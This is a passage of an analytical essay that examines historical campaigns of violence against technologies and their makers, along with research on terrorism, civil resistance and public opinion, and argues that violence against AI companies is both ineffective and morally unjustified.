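The 42 percent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 17 to 67 percent. It also depends on the controls. Without them, it would be only about half as large and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data also include few machines. The average parish had 0.061 of them, or about one for every 16 parishes, so a 42 percent gap amounts to roughly one advertised machine for every 50 parishes.

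Newspaper advertisements miss most threshing machines. Before the riots, they had appeared in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters later attacked machines. Advertisements may have missed more machines in riot areas than elsewhere, which would bias the comparison, because farmers there had an obvious reason not to publicize a new thresher. Some of the apparent delay in adopting machines may therefore be farmers choosing not to advertise them.

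Riot areas may also have differed in ways that the controls don't capture. A parish with many underemployed labourers was more likely to riot, and its farmers had less need for machines because labour was cheap. Voth and Caprettini avoided this kind of problem when testing whether machines caused riots by using differences in soil, which affected where farmers bought threshers but had no other obvious connection to unrest. They had nothing comparable for testing whether riots delayed the adoption of machines.

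They also found that a parish at an average distance from the attacks later had a third more inventors with patents than one where rioters had struck. But this result excludes parishes within 10 kilometres of 15 manufacturing centres, where inventors registered about three-quarters of all patents. So even if the riots discouraged invention in the countryside, most invention was happening elsewhere.

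Still, Hobsbawm's impression agrees with the newspaper data, and a local delay seems more likely than not. Its length depends on how quickly threshing machines would otherwise have spread, which nobody knows. If their number had been growing by 5 percent a year, a 42 percent gap would take about seven years to close, and at 10 percent a year, under four. The world's AI compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate a gap of the same size would close in a little over four months.

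The riots only delayed mechanical threshing, and by the second half of the nineteenth century steam-driven threshing was normal in England. The riots may have had a larger effect on politics, since Voth and Caprettini cite evidence that they helped to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. But that act gave the vote to middle-class men, not farm workers, and two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

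### Why Swing could work, and whether AI is similar

Most farmers could give up a threshing machine without losing much, so a little fear could be enough to make them do it. The machine saved labour in winter, when labour was cheapest, and it was worth using mainly for wheat, since oats and barley cost less to thresh by hand. Parishes also had to support their own poor, so a farmer who put labourers out of work might have to help support them through local taxes. Some magistrates in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using the machines.

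A frontier AI company is in a very different position. If it stopped training new models, it would lose its customers to rivals. Its government is also more likely to protect it than to advise it to give in.

The threat to farmers also lasted unusually long. A farmer lived among the people who had broken the machine and knew they would be short of work again the next winter, so the fear lasted without anyone organising a second campaign. A clandestine group has no such permanent presence around the companies it wants to frighten. It would have to keep attacking, and would risk arrest each time.

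The rioters could also help their own parish by keeping machines out of it, because a thresher in Yorkshire was no use to a farmer in Kent. Keeping data centres out of one district wouldn't protect the jobs there, because AI can do the work from anywhere.

The riots depended on many desperate people. Voth and Caprettini found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, presumably because workers there could leave for other jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers without a place to keep a cow or a few sheep.

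This is the condition most likely to recur. If AI quickly put millions of people out of work and they couldn't find other jobs, unrest on the scale of 1830 would be possible. But that would be a popular revolt, and it would probably affect AI mainly by frightening governments into acting. A small group can't create those conditions by deciding to attack. By the time AI had caused that much unemployment, the models responsible would already exist.

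### Attacks on computing and its researchers

In August 1970, four young opponents of the Vietnam War bombed the University of Wisconsin building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. They wanted to end the university's work for the military. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist with no connection to the centre, and injured several other people. It severely damaged the physics department, which shared the building, and destroyed years of some physicists' work, but did little damage to the centre.

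The centre moved to another building and continued doing mathematics for the Army into the 1980s. Three of the bombers went to prison, and the authorities never found the fourth. Many antiwar marchers in Madison blamed the bombing for the collapse of the movement there, though student protest was fading in much of the country by then.

A French group called CLODO attacked computer companies and a government computer centre, mostly around Toulouse, between 1980 and 1983. Its members saw computers as tools for watching and controlling people. They injured nobody, and they stopped for reasons they never made clear. Police never caught them, so their attacks show what a small group achieved when policing failed. The companies replaced what they had lost. In the same years, the French government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, an early online service, and several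 million were in use by the end of the decade.

Kaczynski's campaign lasted much longer and did far more harm to people. One of the dead owned a computer shop. In June 1993, two bombs within three days badly injured a geneticist in California and a computer scientist at Yale. Both scientists returned to work. The FBI's task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

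The bombings had no visible effect on the technology. According to the Census Bureau, about 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984 and about 37 percent in 1997. Kaczynski did win one concession. In 1995, he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay against industrial society, and the *Washington Post* printed it, splitting the cost with the *New York Times*. Publication gave him readers he still has, but it also led his brother to recognise the writing.

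Some of those readers were in Mexico. In August 2011, a parcel bomb injured two academics at a technological university near Mexico City. A group called Individualists Tending to the Wild, which drew on Kaczynski's ideas, claimed the attack and said its reason was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre. The group later claimed other attacks, including a killing, but not all its claims were credible. Universities tightened their security, and researchers in Mexico and elsewhere kept working on nanotechnology. Within a few years, the group had given up on revolution and was presenting its violence as revenge.

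Unlike the Swing riots, the four campaigns hit only a few people and buildings in fields that employed many thousands, so colleagues elsewhere could carry on without them. The attackers also misjudged who mattered. The man who died in Wisconsin was not working for the Army, and closing a computer shop could not slow down the computer industry. The choice of Mila in Montreal as a target in 2026 looks like a similar mistake.

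### One company and the practice of animal testing

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences suggests that intimidation can sometimes work. Huntingdon, a British company, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997, a television documentary showed its staff mistreating dogs, and two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company. Many of SHAC's supporters only protested, but others threatened and harassed Huntingdon's employees and people at firms that did business with it. In 2001, attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director outside his home.

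Huntingdon came close to collapse. Its share price fell to pennies, and in early 2001 its bank wanted its loan repaid. An American investment bank rescued the company, then withdrew after becoming a target too. No commercial bank in Britain would give Huntingdon an account, so the Bank of England provided one. When insurers left, the government arranged cover. Without this help, the campaign might well have closed the company.

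In 2005, Parliament also created new offences to protect animal research organisations, and the US Congress passed a similar law the following year. American courts convicted six SHAC activists in 2006. In 2009, a British court sentenced seven to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC closed in 2014. Huntingdon moved its stock-market listing to the United States and later merged with other firms under a new name.

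If Huntingdon had closed in 2001, drug companies would still have needed animal tests, because regulators required them before trials on people. Other contractors would have taken the work, and some of it might have moved to countries with weaker rules on animal welfare. SHAC's founders hoped that closing one company would frighten the rest, and perhaps it would have frightened a few, but the legal requirement for tests would have remained.

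Meanwhile, the number of scientific procedures on animals in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 4.1 million in 2013, according to Home Office figures. Most of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice, which was not Huntingdon's main business, so intimidation could still have affected drug testing. But it had not scared British scientists in general away from using animals.

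The wider campaign against animal research had some local successes. Cambridge University dropped its plan for a primate research centre in 2004, partly because of security costs. That same year, Oxford had to stop work on a new animal laboratory when its building contractor pulled out. Work resumed about 16 months later, protected by a court injunction against protesters, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

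Animal testing ended only where governments stopped it. Britain stopped licensing cosmetics tests in 1998, and the European Union later banned both the tests and the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. Many people had campaigned peacefully for these rules, and consumers supported them. Companies could not escape the European ban by moving abroad, because it applied to whatever they sold in Europe. The British decision came before SHAC existed, which weakens any claim that violent activists helped by keeping the issue in the news.

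Huntingdon's rescue is more relevant to AI than its distress. The British government provided banking and insurance to a medium-sized company with a bad reputation because it did not want intimidation to decide which industries could operate. Governments that regard AI as a national priority would have much stronger reasons to do the same for an AI company.

### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a name that separate cells used for attacks on logging, property development, genetic engineering and other things they thought were destroying nature. The ELF began in Britain in 1992 but did most of its damage in the United States. The most active American cell carried out about 20 attacks between 1996 and 2001, mainly arson, which caused tens of millions of dollars in damage but killed nobody.

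Its most famous fire, in 1998, destroyed buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, which planned to expand into forest that environmentalists wanted to preserve for lynx. Local campaigners had been fighting the plan lawfully. The resort rebuilt, and skiers were using the new area by January 2000.

In 2001, the cell set fire to a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because it believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees, but the scientist mostly bred them by conventional methods. The fire also destroyed the work of colleagues, some of whom were trying to save endangered plants. The university rebuilt the centre within four years.

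Genetically engineered crops spread rapidly in the United States during the campaign. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers planted 17 percent of their soybean land with herbicide-tolerant varieties in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001. European farmers still grow very few genetically engineered crops. Activists destroyed crops in the United States and trial plots in Europe, but Europe also had hostile shoppers, supermarkets that removed the products, and governments that stopped approving new varieties between 1998 and 2004. The effect of the destruction in Europe is therefore hard to separate completely from the effect of this wider opposition.

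For several years, the ELF seemed almost impossible to catch. Then one member began cooperating with the FBI and recorded conversations with the others, and the cell broke up. In 2007, a federal judge sentenced ten of its members to prison terms of about three to 13 years and treated some of the arsons as terrorism. By then, the FBI had been calling eco-terrorism and animal-rights extremism its highest domestic terrorism priority, and environmentalists who had never broken a law complained of surveillance.

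### The eight campaigns compared

These campaigns are famous, which may distort the comparison. If threats persuaded a university not to plan a laboratory, historians might never hear of it, so some local successes could be missing. We are much less likely to have missed the disappearance of a whole technology, because many people would have noticed it.

| Campaign | Local effect | Lasting effect on the technology | Cost to the movement |
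|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–17 | Some higher pay for knitters; at least one factory moved away | None known; shearing frames replaced the croppers | 17 men hanged at York alone |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Higher wages in places; probably fewer threshing machines for years | Delay in affected areas, then general adoption | 19 men hanged, nearly 500 people transported |
| Wisconsin bombing, 1970 | One death; the physics department badly damaged | None; the Army centre kept working | Three men jailed; support for the local antiwar movement fell |
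| CLODO, 1980–83 | Offices and equipment damaged | None visible | No arrests |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | Three deaths and 23 people wounded | None visible | Life in prison; lasting notoriety for anti-technology ideas |
| Mexican attacks on researchers, from 2011 | Two academics injured in the first well-known attack; tighter security | None visible | The group gave up on revolution |
| Campaign against Huntingdon, 1999–2014 | The company nearly closed | It survived, and animal research in Britain grew | New laws and long prison sentences |
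| ELF in the United States, 1996–2001 | Costly fires; some research lost | None visible; modified crops spread quickly | Up to 13 years in prison; surveillance of lawful activists |

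## Whether violence wins movements their demands

Eight well-known campaigns can't show how often violence works. Political scientists have studied longer lists of cases, and their estimates of how often terrorism succeeds range from 7 percent to about half. Most of the difference comes from which cases they chose and what they counted as success.

### Terrorism

The low figure is from Abrahms (2006), who in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared each group's stated aims with the results. The groups had achieved three of their 42 aims. Hezbollah achieved two, the departure of foreign forces from Lebanon in 1984 and again in 2000. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third, control of part of Sri Lanka, which they lost in 2009 when the Sri Lankan army destroyed them.

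Abrahms's scoring was lenient. He counted a partly achieved aim as a success, credited terrorism alone even where a peace process might have helped, and deducted nothing for retaliation. If he had also counted aims on which a group made only limited progress, the rate would have been 17 percent. He cites a study in which economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective, worked 34 percent of the time.

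Robert Pape, another political scientist, had reached a much higher figure in 2003 by looking only at suicide attacks. He found 11 suicide campaigns that began and ended between 1980 and 2001. After six of them, the target government moved at least partway towards the attackers' goals. Governments withdrew their forces completely in one case and partly in three, opened negotiations in another, and released a prisoner in the last.

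The two methods give different results for Hamas. Pape credited it with three of the six gains: two partial Israeli withdrawals and the release of its leader. Abrahms credited it with none, because it was nowhere near replacing Israel with an Islamic state, and he noted that the number of Israeli settlers rose steeply during the withdrawals. The leader's release is an odd gain to count in any case, because Israel freed him to get back agents whom Jordan had caught after a failed assassination. Pape himself accepted the usual view that American and Jordanian pressure had brought about the release.

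The samples also differ. Most of the campaigns in Pape's sample came from organisations also fighting guerrilla wars, and ten of the 11 were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Abrahms's list may instead understate how often groups win, since it would leave out any group that had won and disbanded before 2001. The RAND study of how groups end does include such winners, but they made up only a tenth of the groups that had ended.

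*Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) showed that Pape's data can't explain why groups turn to suicide attacks, because they include no cases in which groups didn't. This well-known criticism doesn't affect the success rate.

*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) opens with the line "Terrorism often works," but its evidence for this is a handful of examples and Pape's figure. It also defines success more loosely than winning demands. An attack can succeed by provoking a government response that helps the attackers, such as a brutal crackdown that brings in recruits. By that standard, an attack on an AI company could succeed by making the police harass peaceful campaigners, even if the company went on training models.

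There is better evidence from Israel that terrorism can move public opinion toward the attackers' demands. *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), by the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, compared areas with different numbers of attacks from 1988 to 2006. It found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but that the effect reversed beyond a certain level of violence. The study did not test whether peaceful methods would have done better.

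Abrahms thinks terrorism usually fails because people infer what attackers want from the damage they do. He takes the idea from the psychologist Edward Jones, whose example was a boy who sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. When a group kills civilians, the country it attacks concludes that the group wants to destroy it and sees no point in concessions. In his data, groups that attacked civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets never achieved an aim. He counts businesses as civilian targets, so people who attacked AI companies would fall into this category.

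It's hard to know how much of this is due to the choice of target. A group that can fight an army is usually stronger than one that can't, and that strength may explain the victories. Under either explanation, an anti-AI cell would belong to the less successful kind of group.

### Why these figures transfer poorly to AI

Abrahms counted three successes, all among the eight aims that concerned territory. Groups achieved none of the 22 aims of transforming or destroying a country, and none of the other 12 aims, which were mixed. Kydd and Walter sorted the 42 groups on the State Department's 2005 list by goal and found only four that wanted a policy change. Any success rate for groups that want a law about a technology would therefore be based on very few cases.

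Violence probably has a low chance of halting frontier AI development. Pape noted that most of the gains he counted did not involve anything central to the target country's security or wealth, and several governments think that AI is central to both. A foreign army can also end an occupation on its own by leaving, but terrorists who frightened one government into banning frontier AI would still have to deal with all the others.

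Most attackers may not be aiming at governments. Kydd and Walter describe a goal they call social control, which means changing how individuals behave. Their example is the killing of doctors in the United States to deter others from performing abortions. Frightening AI researchers into quitting would have the same goal. None of the groups on the State Department's list was pursuing social control, so Abrahms's 7 percent success rate doesn't cover it.

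Anti-abortion violence is probably the best guide to how a violent campaign against AI companies would go. In *Aftershocks* (2011), economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. The violence reduced abortion services nearby, but the overall effect was much smaller because many women travelled to providers elsewhere. AI companies' customers can use a provider elsewhere without travelling. So intimidation can change what people do locally without stopping the activity it targets, even when a large part of the public also opposes that activity, as with abortion.

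### Mass movements

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the source of the most quoted statistic in this debate. The article examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to that outcome. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a book of the same name, which made the phrase "more than twice as effective" famous among activists.

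Their explanation is that peaceful campaigns attract many more people, and that governments lose support when they attack unarmed crowds. Soldiers and officials should then start to desert the government. But in their own test, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected.

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled their lists of nonviolent and violent campaigns differently. They found nonviolent campaigns by searching the literature on protest and asking experts what was missing. They took violent campaigns mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The nonviolent list therefore probably omits campaigns that a government crushed in their first weeks, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge in a footnote that this could bias the results towards nonviolence.

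It is easy to work out how large the omission would have to be. Suppose the list has *N* nonviolent campaigns and leaves out *M* others, all of which failed. The true success rate falls to the violent rate when

0.53 × N / (N + M) = 0.26

which gives *M* ≈ 1.04 × *N*. There would have to be about one forgotten failure for every campaign on the list. That's a lot of campaigns for experts to overlook, though not an impossible number if one counts small protests that never got going. Small armed groups that failed are missing too, and adding them would lower the violent rate, so the true requirement is higher.

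Another criticism is that "nonviolent" in these data means *mostly* nonviolent, and many of the campaigns included some rioting or stone-throwing. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, looked at 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots made political liberalisation more likely. If they are right, some of the success credited to peaceful protest may be due to crowds that were not entirely peaceful. However, these were large crowds facing dictatorships, and the finding doesn't extend to someone acting alone in a democracy, even if the weapon is the same.

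The most serious challenge is *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), which re-ran the analysis and got unstable estimates. It concludes that the available comparisons between countries give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but adds that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. It is now hard to justify telling campaigners that peaceful methods are, as a general law, twice as effective as violent ones, though it is still safe to say that violence has never been shown to work better.

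Campaigns of all kinds also succeed less often than they used to. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended by 2019.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

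The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports a bleaker figure, with about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy failing since 2010. This figure presumably covers a narrower set of movements and later years than the earlier one, so the two can't be compared directly.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on the possibility that governments have got better at repression. The movements have become smaller, and they rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation. Governments do seem to have learned to infiltrate peaceful movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have built wide support. This suggests that governments don't expect the violence to help their opponents.

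Nearly all of these campaigns aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out social and economic movements, including the American civil rights movement. Applying their results to a demand for a law or treaty about technology is a large extrapolation, and nobody has shown that it holds. A government can pass a law and stay in power, so it should be easier to persuade. But much of the theory is about soldiers who refuse to shoot and officials who stop obeying, who have no obvious counterpart in a campaign to restrict AI.

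The campaigns in the data are also much larger than anything the AI industry has faced. Since 2010, the average nonviolent campaign has involved 1.3 percent of the population at its peak, which in the United States would be more than four million people. No protest against AI has come close to that size. The typical violent campaign is a civil war, so the few people who have attacked the AI industry resemble neither kind of campaign.

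### Public opinion and the radical flank effect

Campaigners in a democracy mostly depend on public support, so how violence affects public opinion may be more relevant than whether revolutions succeed. The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's extreme wing has on support for its moderates. Extremists could raise that support by making the moderates look reasonable, or lower it if the public blames the whole movement.

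*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Those who read about radicals using tactics such as property destruction or violence supported the moderates more. Every participant read the same description of the moderates, so the moderates seemed less extreme only because of the contrast with the radicals. Radical demands did not have this effect.

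But *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, points the other way. In six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protesters blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of them, people also became less favourable to the cause itself.

These results are compatible. A person can think worse of a movement because of its extremists and better of a moderate group within it, provided they can distinguish the moderates from the extremists. The 2022 experiment made this easy by describing two separate groups side by side, but news reports don't. Someone who had never heard of PauseAI before the April firebombing might well remember that the defendant had been on its forum and forget that he had no role in the group. People who support a moderate organisation in a survey also may not support a treaty.

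Outside the laboratory, Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns that had an armed movement alongside them with those that didn't. The campaigns were again attempts to overthrow governments or win independence. According to an article on PeaceWorker, they found that violence generally had no direct benefit and did some indirect harm, because fewer people joined a peaceful campaign when others were fighting for the same cause.

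The two best studies of voting come from the United States, and they reach different conclusions. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests later gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect, as newspapers and politicians turned from civil rights to crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the riots from other influences on the 1968 election. Riots were less likely where it rained in the week after Martin Luther King's murder in April, and rain in April shouldn't otherwise change how people vote in November. He estimates that the violence moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election.

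In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on education spending ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. They found that people living nearer to the riot shifted towards the liberal side, apparently because it brought new Black and white voters to the polls. Many of these voters were still voting more than a decade later.

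The results may differ because different people were reacting. Wasow measured a national white majority, much of which felt threatened, whereas the voters in Los Angeles lived close to the grievance and many of them shared it. It is unclear which is the better guide for AI. People who want a treaty need national majorities, as in 1968, but many voters already dislike the idea of superhuman AI, so an attack wouldn't have to persuade them of that. In both cases thousands of people took part, so others could see that the anger was widespread, which an attack by one person doesn't show.

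### Whether violence has hidden successes

Some of Yudkowsky's readers did not accept the statistics he appealed to. One, who had reviewed the research on protest, cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled experiments where people read news stories about protests and then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. This reader was therefore much more confident that violence doesn't help than that it backfires.

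Another reader replied that the literature can't be trusted, because researchers don't want to write papers saying that violent protest works and reviewers don't want to approve them. The reader added that successful violent organisations can frighten people out of calling them violent, or turn public anger against their opponents, and that experiments using news stories would never detect either effect.

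The complaint that journals are biased against findings that violence works is weaker than it sounds. Pape published his findings in a leading political science journal, and so did Enos, Kaufman and Sands. In 2006 Abrahms was arguing against what he described as the prevailing view, that terrorism is effective, and two years later Stephan and Chenoweth described a similar consensus about violence in general. Any bias at that time may have favoured findings that violence works, though today's reviewers may well be kinder to papers that praise peaceful protest. Caprettini and Voth dropped their result about delayed mechanisation from the published version of their paper on the Swing riots, but the estimate was imprecise enough to explain that without political bias.

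Publication bias could still have shifted the averages a little. The 0.25 for peaceful protest might be too high, and the true figure for violent protest might be slightly above zero. But the bias would have to be very large for the true effect of violent protest to be a good reason to attack anyone.

The objection about intimidation is more interesting, because intimidation plainly happens. People who live under an armed group learn not to criticise it, so surveys taken there are unreliable. However, fear affects what people say much more than it affects the record of what governments did. Abrahms and Chenoweth counted withdrawals, independence and changes of regime, which are hard to hide. Another reader made this point about Hamas, asking whether its violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. Governments hate to admit that they gave in to terrorists, but this mostly hides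 why they made a concession, not the concession itself. It is much easier to miss a scientist quietly changing fields than a government making a concession.

To silence critics, a group must also be able to keep punishing them for years. Nobody who has attacked the AI industry has had anything like that power, and people freely condemned the April attack, including those who most want AI stopped.

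Readers also brought up the American and Russian revolutions, which succeeded by force. One reply pointed out that Yudkowsky had limited his claim, saying it held especially in countries with functioning police. Many of the violent campaigns in the data took place where the state was weak or had lost control of territory. The countries that lead in frontier AI have strong states, so the overall 26 percent success rate for violent campaigns probably overstates the chance of success there.

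### Opinion after the attacks of 2026

No pollster seems to have published a survey showing whether the 2026 attacks changed people's views of AI companies or of groups that campaign for AI safety. Yudkowsky's statement that violence had already harmed the cause is a judgement, and so is the opposite view that it had little effect on public opinion.

Even a poll with the same questions before and after April would be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious security flaws in every major operating system, appeared in the same month as the firebombing. That news gave people another reason to fear AI, and a poll would not separate its effect from that of the firebombing.

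A better test would be an experiment in which researchers show a random half of participants a report of the attack and the other half an unrelated story, then ask separately about AI companies, campaign groups and a treaty. The separate questions matter because people might come to distrust the campaigners but still want the treaty, or feel sorry for an executive whose home was attacked but still want his company regulated.

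## Why people who fear extinction from AI reject violence

Most people who think AI could wipe out humanity also think nobody should attack the people building it. After the April firebombing, critics argued that these two beliefs are inconsistent. Statistics on how often violence works are only a partial answer, because the critics' argument is about what someone who expects extinction ought to do.

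### The charge of inconsistency

In Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a newsletter columnist asks what moral framework could let someone who expects human extinction stop at writing articles and giving speeches. The columnist blames utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences overall, and says that most of those who warn about AI hold it. On this reading, a worse threat justifies a more extreme response. The columnist accepts that campaigners may prefer petitions and that their condemnations of violence seem sincere, but thinks those condemnations will sound hollow until somebody explains what campaigners will do if petitions fail and the companies keep building.

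Other critics claim that anyone who truly expected extinction would use violence, so those who refuse must be cowards or frauds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collects posts making this claim in his essay *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One poster calls it incoherent to say that nobody may use force to stop an AI executive who really is about to cause human extinction. Mowshowitz considers this reasoning a trap because it lets critics dismiss people who support violence as dangerous and people who reject it as insincere, without anyone having to think about whether AI is dangerous.

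Some critics also say that the warnings themselves lead to violence. The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

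The charge of inconsistency comes down to this:

1. Unless somebody stops it, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Attacking the people who build it would make that less likely.
3. When everyone's life is at stake, people ought to do whatever makes extinction less likely.
4. So people who expect AI to kill everyone ought to attack those who build it.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. People who fear extinction accept the first, so to reject the conclusion they have to reject at least one of the others.

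### High stakes and useless acts

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says he thinks violence against any one AI executive or company would be useless because others would take over their work. He compares it to a parent killing puppies because their child may have terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

One reader thought this comparison would never persuade an attacker, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while an AI executive does have something to do with AI. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to someone who tries to end cancer by killing smokers. This comparison is better because it includes the attacker's mistake of assuming that harming something connected with a danger must reduce the danger.

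Yudkowsky also points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They thought the spread of nuclear weapons could kill their families, and they responded by building a coalition for international controls, not by attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it.

A little algebra shows what the size of the stakes does and doesn't change. Let *S* be how bad extinction would be, *q* the amount by which an attack lowers its probability, and *h* the direct harm the attack does. Someone who cares only about consequences should favour the attack only if

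q × S > h

The critics are right that when *S* is enormous, even a tiny *q* could be enough. But *q* can also be negative, and then a larger *S* makes the attack worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes this point about people who think they have nothing left to lose. Raising the chance of extinction from 98 to 99 percent would still be a catastrophe, because it would halve the remaining chance of survival. If that chance depends mainly on a treaty, an attack that made a treaty less likely would be a terrible bet.

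The argument therefore depends on whether *q* is positive, which can't be inferred from the size of the stakes. The evidence on protest and terrorism suggests that violence seldom helps, but is less clear on how often it backfires. That is enough to rebut the claim that consistency requires people who fear extinction to attack, but it doesn't prove that *q* could never be positive. Someone who rejected violence for this reason alone would have to reconsider whenever the facts changed.

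### Rules against killing

Mowshowitz writes that political violence would be immoral even if it were effective. PauseAI takes the same view in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, saying it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would fail to serve its goals. Someone who believes this can expect extinction and refuse to kill without contradiction. The critics' argument works only against people who think good enough consequences can justify anything.

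Philosophers disagree about whether moral rules still hold when the stakes are huge. Absolutists think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. Threshold deontologists think the rule holds until enough lives depend on breaking it. The survival of humanity would presumably pass any such threshold, so their view allows violence in some imaginable cases. But it would usually permit a killing only if the killing prevented the catastrophe and nothing milder could.

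The law on defending other people similarly allows deadly force, in general, only when the threat is imminent and the force is necessary. An executive asleep at home is not about to kill anyone, and his company would carry on without him. The post about stopping an executive by force therefore fails even by the standards of people who accept killing in self-defence.

Utilitarians can have firm rules too. Yudkowsky refers people who ask whether effective terrorism would be acceptable to an older essay of his, which argues that evolution made humans good at convincing themselves that whatever gives them power is also best for everyone. Someone who concludes that he must do something terrible for the greater good is therefore more likely to have reasoned badly than to have found a real exception. A utilitarian who accepts this will do better by following a rule against killing than by calculating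 case by case. Such a rule is the "logical ceiling on justified action" that the Dossier columnist says the ideology lacks.

### The unilateralist's curse

There is a statistical reason to distrust anyone who decides alone that violence is necessary. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider situations in which any of many people could act on behalf of everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the benefit.

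Suppose that ten well-meaning people are considering an act whose true value is −1, meaning that it would do harm. Each of them estimates the value with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person will think the act is good only if their error is greater than +1. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(1) ≈ 0.16

where *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten thinks the act is good is

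P = 1 − (1 − p)^10 ≈ 0.82

Each of the ten people has an 84 percent chance of judging the act correctly, yet the harmful act still happens about four times in five, even if nobody is selfish or biased. On average, the highest of the ten estimates of the act's value is about +0.5.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one person approves of worse acts in larger groups:

| True value of the act | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
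|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 21% | 90% | Over 99% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 74% |

Many thousands of people now worry about AI, so it would be surprising if none ever decided that violence was a good idea. One apparently did, but that is poor evidence that their shared beliefs lead to violence.

Most people who think violence is justified never commit any, so the true chances of violence are lower than in the model. People who worry about AI also read many of the same writers, so their errors aren't independent, as they are in the model. That makes it less likely that one person will be wrong alone, but more likely that the whole group will be wrong together.

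Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking what the act would be worth if you were the only person in favour of it. In one of their examples, where good and bad acts are equally common, each of two people should act only if they value the act above 0.54, and each of four people only if they value it above 1. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), has a simpler remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought". People can go on believing that everyone else is wrong, but should leave the decision to laws and institutions that stop anyone from acting alone.

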